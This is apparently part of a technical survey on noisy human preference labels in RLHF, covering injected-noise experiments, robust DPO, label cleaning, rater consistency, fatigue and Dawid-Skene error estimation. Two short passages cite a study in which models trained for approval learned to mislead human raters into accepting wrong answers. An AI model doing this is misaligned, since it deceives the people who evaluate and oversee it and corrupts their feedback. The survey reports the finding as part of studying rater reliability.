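Some raters also say how much better a response is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ratings from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and learned from the data how large a reward gap each rating represents. They added either random noise, which replaces a rating with any of the seven levels, or what they call systematic shift, which moves it one level up or down with equal probability. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The last column is calculated from the random noise rule, under which three of the seven levels favour the other response.

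| Ratings altered | Accuracy after shift | Accuracy after random noise | Preferences reversed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Accuracy did not change when the researchers shifted every rating by one level, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. The test is too mild to support this conclusion. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can never make the worse response win. The shift also has no consistent direction, so its errors partly cancel. The experiment includes no rater with a consistent bias, such as always scoring the longer response one level too high. It also applies the noise only to the researchers' own method, so it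 does not show whether other methods would have performed just as well.

Changing every rating by one level did less damage than replacing a quarter of them at random, so the share of altered labels is a poor measure of harm.

#### Simulated teachers

*B-Pref*, the 2021 benchmark with simulated raters, was designed for robots and other control tasks. Its simulated teachers compare short clips of behaviour and know the true reward, but they depart from it in five ways:

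- A stochastic teacher chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close choices vary.
- A myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.
- A teacher who makes mistakes reverses some answers at a fixed rate.
- A teacher who skips gives no answer when both clips are poor.
- A teacher who calls ties marks two clips as equal when their rewards are close.

Only the third flips labels at random, as most corrections assume. Skipped queries add no wrong labels, but they reduce coverage by leaving out comparisons of poor behaviour. Ties are informative if the training method can use them. The myopic teacher always overrates, for example, a clip in which a robot stumbles at the start and then walks well, and more labels from the same teacher will not correct this bias.

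Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, adapted the five types to 30 simulated users who marked single clips as good or bad. The noise altered 16% of labels in one test and 28% in another. Their method sorts users with similar preferences into two, three or five groups and trains one reward model for each group. In most settings, the group models served users better than a single shared model or a separate model for each user, and this remained largely true with the added noise.

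However, Kim and colleagues drew a new noise type at random for every label, so no simulated user was consistently myopic. Real raters may have lasting biases. A method that groups raters by their answers could put raters with the same bias together and learn the bias as if it were a preference, and this test would not reveal that error.

### Does knowing the flip rate help?

Robust DPO needs a flip rate, and in an experiment the researcher can supply the exact rate of the added flips. On the film reviews, robust DPO with the exact rate reached a mean reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. The rates that Wang and colleagues tried for robust DPO included 20% and 40%. It was already 7.5 points ahead of ordinary DPO with no added flips, and its lead grew to 9.9 points at 20% flips and 15.3 points at 40%.

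Robust DPO has no such advantage over methods that resist noise without using a rate. Dr. DPO beat it by 3.1 points at 20% flips and by 0.8 points at 40%. In the test by Nishimori and colleagues described earlier, robust DPO with the true rate did no better than ordinary DPO at 40% flips, and the sigmoid loss beat both by more than 5 points.

In theory, this could happen for two reasons. The de-biased loss gives large weights to individual labels, which adds random error when data are limited. Also, if the original labels contain mistakes, the added flip rate is not the total error rate, so even the "true" rate may be the wrong one to use. Robust DPO had its clearest success on the film reviews, where the original labels were all correct. These experiments therefore give little reason to estimate a flip rate precisely if the only goal is better-ranked responses. They hardly test whether the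 correction recovers the size of preferences, which in theory is the main advantage of knowing the rate.

### Cleaning the labels instead

A developer can also look for bad labels before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They added no noise and relied on the errors already in the data, so their benchmark is a useful check on the experiments above. Some methods use a language model or a group of reward models to flag labels that look wrong, while others use rules of thumb, such as keeping only complex prompts. For most of the flagging methods, Yeh and Li tested both removing the suspect labels and flipping them.

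They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives average scores for two of the approaches. The scores have no natural unit, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judges, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
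| GPT-4o judges, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing labels that a majority of reward models rejected gave the highest score on every dataset. Flipping the same labels gave a lower score than no cleaning on three datasets.

Flipping flagged labels is riskier than removing them because it turns any correct label among them into an error. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a cleaning method flags 250 labels, of which 100 are wrong. Removing them leaves 100 wrong labels out of 750, or 13%. Flipping them corrects 100 labels but makes 150 correct ones wrong, which leaves 250 wrong out of 1,000, or 25%. Removal lowers the error rate whenever flagged labels are wrong more often than average, while flipping lowers it only if more than half of them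 are wrong. Yeh and Li also found that many flagged items in HelpSteer2 had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping cannot help with such prompts because neither order of the responses is useful.

Yeh and Li's benchmark could not measure how many errors each method found, because nobody knows which labels in its datasets are wrong. The reward model that scored the results may rate responses much as the six reward models used for cleaning do. If so, removing labels that conflict with those six models' ratings would raise the score without making the responses better. Yeh and Li also report how often each model trained on cleaned data won or tied against the one trained on uncleaned data, but a rate above 50% is weak evidence of improvement because it includes ties.

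In one study, robust DPO without data cleaning scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Chowdhury and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that robust DPO scored higher on HH-RLHF without added flips. The three studies used different models, settings and judges, so they do not establish which result is typical, but they show that success with injected flips does not reliably predict performance on the errors raters actually make.

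### What added noise can and cannot establish

Injecting noise is a realistic test when the noise in actual use will also be added on purpose. If a privacy scheme will flip 20% of labels at random, an experiment with 20% random flips reproduces exactly the noise the scheme will add. The experiment can show whether a correction that is valid in theory also works with a large network, limited data and imperfect training, which the proofs do not establish.

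Experiments with added noise can more easily show that a method fails than that it will work with ordinary raters. Dr. DPO collapses when labels are flipped according to length, which is enough to refute a general claim that it is robust to wrong labels. Success with random flips supports a much narrower conclusion, because those flips satisfy the assumption from which the correction was derived. The method may not work as well if real errors are more common on some questions or favour a certain style.

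The stated flip rates also understate the total noise when the original labels contain errors. If 25% of the original labels are wrong at random, adding 20% flips brings the total to 35%, and adding 40% brings it to 45%. Even the run with "no added flips" then uses labels that are 25% wrong, so none of the runs shows how the methods behave on clean labels.

Errors in the test labels also distort the comparison. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that ranks every pair correctly will score only 75%, and differences in accuracy between models will appear half as large as they are. GAPO's measured accuracy of 66.8% without added flips would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 84%. If the test errors have a pattern, the less accurate model can score higher. For example, if the original raters overvalued length, some of the flips towards shorter responses would correct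 real mistakes, but what the model learned from them would lower its measured accuracy.

The experimenter also has an advantage in tuning. Wang and colleagues chose the best settings for each method at each noise level. A developer can do this only with a trusted way to compare the trained models, which could also be used to check the labels directly.

Finally, experimenters set the added errors before training begins. Wen and colleagues found that human raters accepted more wrong answers after a model had been trained for approval. No fixed pattern of flips can reproduce this, since the raters' mistakes depend on what the model has learned to write. Testing for it requires people to judge the trained model's responses.

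## Measurements of real raters

In most preference datasets, one person labels each pair of responses once, so the labels do not show how reliable the raters are. To measure this, researchers can ask the same person again, compare different people's answers, or use questions with known answers. The first two methods do not require a known answer, so they also work for judgements of helpfulness or harm. However, asking again misses mistakes that the rater repeats, and comparing people misses mistakes that they all share.

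### Similar prompts rated by the same person

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more.

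| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. In a robustness check with the same threshold of 0.9, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The average difference of 23.7 points fits this rate better than a rate of 20%, because if 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by at least about 59 points on average.

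Neither rate measures how often people change their minds. The similarity threshold applies to prompts, but PRISM raters score responses, so a rater who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a bad answer to the same question can be counted as inconsistent. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses.

PluriHarms avoids this problem because its raters score the prompts themselves, but the lower threshold admits pairs of prompts that differ in substance. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of them differ in harm. In one of these four, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The four pairs supply 392 of the observations, and in those a rater may be right to score the two prompts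 differently.

The other three pairs make the same request in different words:

| Request | Average scores for the two wordings | Raters whose scores differ by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts about Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across these three pairs, 29% of the observations differ by more than 15 points, so inconsistency is still common even without the doubtful cases. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

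For the app question, many raters gave very different scores to the two wordings, but the changes went in both directions and the average barely moved. Averaging over many raters would remove this kind of error. For the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points, and more ratings of either wording would not remove the gap. The gap is an error only if the two prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgment. A rater could reasonably find a request to maximize power output less hostile than one to ignore alarms.

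### The 44 repeated items

In 44 PRISM cases, the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt on different occasions. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases from pairs that were already inconsistent, which excluded repeats with similar scores, so the cases show that large changes happen but not how often.

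Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the cases by probable cause. They attributed 25 to raters having no real preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

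Ghafouri and colleagues placed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, in the "no real preference" category, largely because of their coding rules. They assigned a case to that category if they could see no plausible basis for a preference, and they had decided that greetings offer none. They regard the pattern as support for their categories, but the greeting scores could equally come from someone who moves the slider carelessly when nothing is at stake.

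### Do inconsistent raters judge differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared consistent and inconsistent raters in PluriHarms. For each rater, they divided the variance of scores within a harm theme, such as privacy, by the variance of randomly selected scores from the same rater. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65.

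This ratio measures how much scores vary across different prompts, not whether a rater would give the same score again. It can make strict raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose a lenient rater scores five harmless prompts at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five prompts on one harm theme at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100. The ratio for the harm theme is 0.27 for the lenient rater and 0.12 for the strict one, because three of the strict rater's scores are capped at 100. Yet each rater could repeat their own scores exactly. The reported link between consistency and severity may therefore be partly due to the scale's maximum.

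To see whether the difference matters in practice, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half of raters could vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150, so the reported percentage may combine both comparisons. The changed verdicts are not necessarily better. If the ratio partly measures leniency, the filter changes verdicts by removing lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model, which they call an open question.

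Richer noise models, which can give each rater and each item its own parameters, might explain all these inconsistencies without a theory of missing preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but reply that the different causes need different remedies. They say developers should discard answers with no opinion behind them, but reword questions whose answers depend on phrasing. They also argue that standard noise models are badly suited to a bias in one direction, such as leniency.

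The point about leniency is weak, since a model can include a severity term for each rater. The point about remedies is stronger, because no later analysis can recover an opinion that a rater never had. A noise model could learn to ignore answers given without an opinion, but it would need repeated ratings to identify them. Most preference datasets lack the data that both sides of this argument need.

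### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of preference labels. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. A language model had selected pairs that differed substantially. Participants rated one response "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or rated the two "about the same". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

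| Original answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Each of the 75 original answers favoured one response over the other, so the 24 changes may include moves to "about the same" as well as reversals. The overall 68% has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points, and probably more, because only ten people answered. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Some people may have had good reasons to change their minds, for example if the question no longer mattered to them. Converting the 68% into a flip rate requires further assumptions, which are covered in the next section.

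Raters are more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the original. This is a loose standard, since even two different raters were within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons. Similarity is also easier to judge consistently than quality, because raters do not have to weigh one strength against another.

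Wu tested whether people notice when their answers are changed. Fifty participants chose between pairs of chatbot responses and explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Many then gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. This is good evidence that written explanations are a poor check on labels, but weaker evidence that the labels are unstable, because people who forget which response they chose might still choose it again.

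### Agreement between raters

Measured agreement varies widely between tasks. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF in 56.1% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Wu cites 63% agreement between the dataset's own researchers and its raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 text-labelling studies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.61 in the seven more reliable studies and 0.28 in the other seven. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967.

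Agreement also depends on how close the choice is. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia. They agreed less when the two systems were closely matched, with a kappa of 0.43 in one such comparison. Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The raters' written comments showed that they had different priorities, so some of this disagreement was not error.

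The treatment of ties can greatly change how much raters appear to agree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave the same answer in 44% of comparisons and opposite answers in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one person declared a tie and the other chose one of the ideas. Without the option to declare a tie, many of the ties might have become arbitrary votes for one idea.

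#### Why agreement is not accuracy

A developer who keeps the raters who agree with each other most often can end up with the less accurate ones. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, and who err independently, agree on 74.5% of comparisons between two responses. If another two always choose the longer response, they agree on 100% of comparisons, even if the longer response is better only 60% of the time.

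High agreement between AI judges is ambiguous in the same way. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two language models gave exactly the same answer 82% of the time, far more often than two people did. The models may have judged more carefully than the people or shared a preference for certain ideas.

Agreement between large groups can be almost perfect even when individual answers are hard to predict. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's response. They repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the popularity of four positions from each half. The reliability of the two estimates was 0.975 for advertisements labelled as sponsored and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. The best model they tested predicted only 51% and 56% of individual answers from three options. A bias that all raters shared would appear in both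 halves and leave the reliability high. Ai and colleagues point out that these figures do not set a ceiling on human performance.

Self-agreement has the same limitation. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, had ten people choose a robot's actions in the same 20 scenarios twice, without telling them about the repeats, and gave more weight to people who repeated their choices. This weighting is reasonable for predicting what each person will choose, but if there were a correct answer, it would favour anyone with a fixed bias.

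Researchers need questions with known answers to measure rater accuracy. In the study by Wen and colleagues described earlier, raters misjudged 31% to 43% of outputs even before training taught the models to mislead them.

### Fatigue and time on task

Rater fatigue is a standard example of unmodelled error, but there is little direct evidence about the size of its effect. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) found no published figures for the effect of fatigue on specific tasks, so its simulation of labelling work used assumed values, such as a 2% drop in performance at each step.

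*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign that they were paying less attention.

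Fatigue is only one possible explanation. The students worked faster over time, but speed had no clear relation to agreement. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Later batches took longer to finish and overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation. Abdulmumin and colleagues blame scheduling and academic pressure, but the high early agreement is also suspicious. Students who label the same 901 tweets within a minute of each other are working side by side or at the same pace, and they could have discussed the answers even though the labelling software hid the others' labels.

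*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, analysed two sets of image-labelling tasks from a professional platform, one of 196,446 tasks and one of 16,000. Ambiguous images, differences in skill and long periods of uninterrupted work all predicted that a worker would disagree with the majority. The study measured disagreement rather than error, so it misses mistakes shared by most workers.

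Medical imaging provides better evidence because later tests can show whether a reader missed a disease. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change significantly as they read up to 200 women's images without a long break. The odds ratio for detection was 0.998 for every five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to an 8% fall in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise, so the study rules out a steep decline but not a modest one.

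An earlier study of mammograms suggests that readers' standards can shift during a session. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues analysed more than 170,000 cases from seven readers in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (2012). Readers called back 2.3% more women for further tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The extra callbacks could mean more cancers found or more false alarms, so the readers' threshold changed, but not necessarily their accuracy.

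Very long shifts, however, may increase errors. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 8,062 images that ten trainee radiologists interpreted during shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies. The increase in the first study amounts to one more discrepancy per hundred images, far less than the ordinary disagreement about which of two chatbot responses is better. These figures may not apply to preference labels, since radiologists have more training and more at stake than most raters.

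### The rater-state hypothesis

Besides making raters careless, fatigue could also change what they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on their labels would then respond this way to distressed users. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data.

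Its calculations show how such a bias could survive in a large dataset. If strain affects 20% of labels and makes the comforting response 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/β), or about 3.3 if the penalty strength β is 0.1.

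Shared working conditions could also make the raters' answers correlated. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their answers would be only as informative as those of 48 independent raters. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference comparisons. The most direct of their five predictions is that the more distressing content raters see, the more they prefer validating responses. Testing this would require records that only AI developers and their contractors hold. The other four predictions are about how trained models behave, which has many possible explanations, including a company's decision to make its model warmer.

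The proposed research would start with an audit of 200 prompts in four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and safety refusal. A pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model. Its stated purpose is to check that the proposed measures of emotional style work. The pilot could not show how strain affects human raters, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu 3's preference training.

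### Which assumptions of the flip model fail?

The simple flip model assumes that every label is flipped independently and with the same probability in both directions.

The measurements count most clearly against the assumption of a constant error rate. When questions were reworded in PluriHarms, 5% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points on the Goldman Sachs question, compared with 24% on the reactor question. This difference is partly because scores near zero have little room to vary, but the app question, with scores near the middle of the scale, was also much less stable. The retest also suggests that the error rate varies, but it is not decisive, and close choices vary even without errors.

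Which labels are wrong can matter as much as how many are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF in two ways. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. This test is harsher than real rater error because it reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas raters in the retest kept more than half of their slight preferences.

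The independence of rater errors also looks doubtful. If the two reactor prompts are equivalent, the difference in wording moved many raters in the same direction. The Setswana labels agreed far more when the students worked at the same time, which independent errors at a constant rate would not produce. The reactor scores and the change in mammogram readers' thresholds after a break are also evidence against symmetry, since both shifts favour one answer over the other.

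The evidence against independence and symmetry comes from judgements of single items, not from comparisons of two responses. Comparing responses side by side could cancel biases that affect both equally, such as a rater's general leniency, but it would not cancel a bias towards one kind of response, such as a longer or more comforting one.

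## How rater noise can be estimated

Correcting for rater error requires a flip rate or a table of error rates for each rater. The measurements in the previous section (repeated answers, agreement between raters, and known answers) can also supply these numbers. Each misses some kinds of error, so it helps to combine them.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the standard model of rater error in 1979, to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers. It assumes that every item has one true answer and gives each rater a table showing how likely they are to give each possible answer for each true answer. With two possible answers, A and B, the table has two free numbers, the rater's accuracy when A is right and when B is right. The model also assumes that raters err independently given the true answer, so if one rater misjudges an item, the others are no more likely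 to misjudge it.

The analyst knows neither the true answers nor the tables. Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates both by repeating two steps:

1. Use the current tables to calculate the probability of each true answer for every item.
2. Recount each rater's correct and wrong answers, using these probabilities as fractional counts, and update the estimate of how common each true answer is.

Suppose the current estimates give three raters accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and A and B are equally common. The first rater votes for A and the other two vote for B. The first vote multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other two multiply the odds of B by 4 and 2.33, or 9.33 together. The probability of A is therefore 49%, and in the recount, the first rater's vote counts as 0.49 of a correct answer and 0.51 of an error.

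EM never lowers the likelihood of the recorded labels from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution that is only locally the best, so the starting values matter. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of such methods, compares EM with majority voting on three sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The share of wrong final labels fell from 34.9% with majority voting to 30.0% with EM on one set, from 21.3% to 12.0% on another, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on the third.

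### When agreement determines accuracy

The agreement rate between two raters does not determine their accuracies. If they agree on 74% of items, one could be right 90% of the time and the other 80%, or both could be right about 85% of the time.

A third rater resolves this in the simplest case, where the two answers are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both. Two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rearranging gives

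2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Rater 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the analyst must assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

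This estimate needs a lot of data. With 1,000 shared items, rater 1's estimated accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points if the analyst knew the true answers. Reaching 0.9 points from agreement alone would take about seven times as many items. The calculation fails if a rater is close to guessing. If rater 3 were right only 52% of the time, raters 2 and 3 would agree on 51.2% of items, and 1,000 items would be too few to distinguish this from 50%.

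The review by Ibrahim and colleagues explains that three raters are still enough in the general model if they label enough of the same items and their tables are invertible. With two possible answers, a rater's table is invertible unless the rater is equally likely to give a particular answer whichever one is true. The solution is unique except for which answer is which, and assuming that raters are mostly right settles that.

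Counting every combination of three raters' answers requires many items that all three have labelled. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, show that counts from pairs of raters can be enough. Their simplest method requires that, for each possible answer, some rater almost never gives that answer wrongly. One very good rater who shares items with everyone else can meet this condition for the others. Since the project manager does not know who that rater is, the paper suggests having every pair of raters label some of the same items.

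Having every pair of raters label some of the same items is expensive in a large project. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use designated raters to estimate the missing agreement between raters who share no items. Suppose raters M and N share no items, but M shares items with designated rater R, N shares items with designated rater L, and R and L share items with each other. In the simple two-answer case, if 2 × agreement − 1 is 0.48 for M and R, 0.24 for N and L, and 0.48 for R and L, then the value for M and N would be 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.24, which means they would agree on 62% of items.

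### The same agreement with shared error

Now suppose that the three raters judge only which answer looks better, and that appearances are misleading on 20% of items, equally often in favour of A and B. The raters recognize the better-looking answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. All their agreement rates are the same as before, so the analyst again estimates accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But the first rater is right only when they read a truthful appearance correctly or misread a misleading one:

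0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

The true accuracies of the other two are 68% and 62%. When all three agree, the fitted model gives their answer a 98.8% chance of being right, but the true chance is 79%. With more raters of the same kind, the model's confidence approaches 100%, while the accuracy of the combined label cannot rise above 80%.

Adding one good expert to the panel does not fix the estimates. Suppose an expert is not misled by appearances, is right 95% of the time, and errs independently of the others. This expert agrees with the three raters on about 72%, 66% and 61% of items. The Dawid-Skene model fits these figures exactly by treating appearance as the truth and giving the expert an accuracy of 77%. It therefore ranks the expert below rater 2, whose true accuracy is 68%. Because the fit is exact, no test of the model's fit to the labels would reveal the mistake.

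The review by Ibrahim and colleagues describes an extension for raters who share errors. The extension groups raters whose answers are correlated and gives each group an intermediate answer, which may differ from the truth. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, methods that first estimated the groups were more accurate than methods that ignored them. This approach works when different groups make different mistakes. The three raters in the example form a single group, so it cannot estimate how often their shared impression is wrong.

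### Retests

Retests need only one rater. If a rater's underlying answer is stable and each label flips independently with probability η, the two labels match when neither or both flip:

agreement = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η)

The 68% agreement in the three-day retest described earlier therefore implies a flip rate of 20%. With only 75 repeated pairs, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 31%.

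The 20% estimate also depends on the assumptions. If raters remembered and repeated their first answer on 30% of the pairs, the same 68% agreement would imply a flip rate of 35%. If each rater had an 80% chance of choosing A because the choice was close, agreement would be 68% without any mistakes. Variation between items can make the estimate too low. If half of the items have no flips and the other half have a 40% flip rate, the average is 20%, but the retest estimate would be 14%.

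As noted earlier, retests miss a stable bias. A rater who always chooses the longer response would get an estimated flip rate of zero.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use retests to estimate how carefully a rater works. In their model, the rater considers a share v of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Half of the coin tosses match the careful answer, so the flip rate is (1 − v)/2. A rater who is careful 80% of the time has a flip rate of 10%. Retest agreement is

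1/2 + v(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how often a careful rater gives a different answer the second time.

Liu and colleagues compare retests with having an expert judge the same pairs. On a close pair, where a careful rater and the expert each have a 60% chance of preferring A, they agree 52% of the time. A rater who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time, so each check does very little to distinguish the two raters. On a clear pair, where the careful rater and the expert each have a 95% chance of preferring A, they agree 90.5% of the time, while the coin-tosser still agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 expert-checked labels to detect carelessness reliably. Retests needed fewer in many of the settings they tried.

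The advantage depends on why raters split on close pairs. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, retests work well because each careful rater is consistent. If instead each rater picks A 60% of the time, a careful rater also agrees with themselves only 52% of the time, and the advantage disappears. The formula also assumes that a rater who was careful with a pair the first time is careful with it again. If lapses are independent each time, a rater who is careful 80% of the time has a retest agreement of 82% instead of 90%. An analyst who sets δ to zero would then estimate that the rater is careful only 64% of the time.

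Payment based on retests could encourage raters to follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the first response. Reversing the order of the responses on the second showing exposes this rule, because the rater then contradicts themselves every time, but it does not expose a rule based on length.

### Presentation order

If a program puts the two responses in random order, raters without position bias should choose the first response half the time. Any excess measures the bias. If a rater chooses the first response 55% of the time, one explanation is that they choose it without comparing the two on 10% of pairs, since 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%.

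Random order also makes this bias symmetric, as shown earlier. On average, the careless choices act like coin tosses and add 5% to the flip rate. The usual corrections apply.

Analysts should calculate the excess separately for each rater. If half of the raters favour the first response and the other half favour the second equally strongly, the raters together choose the first response 50% of the time, even though every rater is biased. The method does not detect a preference for length, confidence or any other feature that stays with a response when the order changes.

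### Known answers, planted errors and obvious pairs

Comparing ratings with known answers measures accuracy directly and catches errors that all raters share. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their review that a few known answers can also improve the error tables that EM produces. But questions with known answers may be easier than the rest, or raters may recognize them as tests and take more care.

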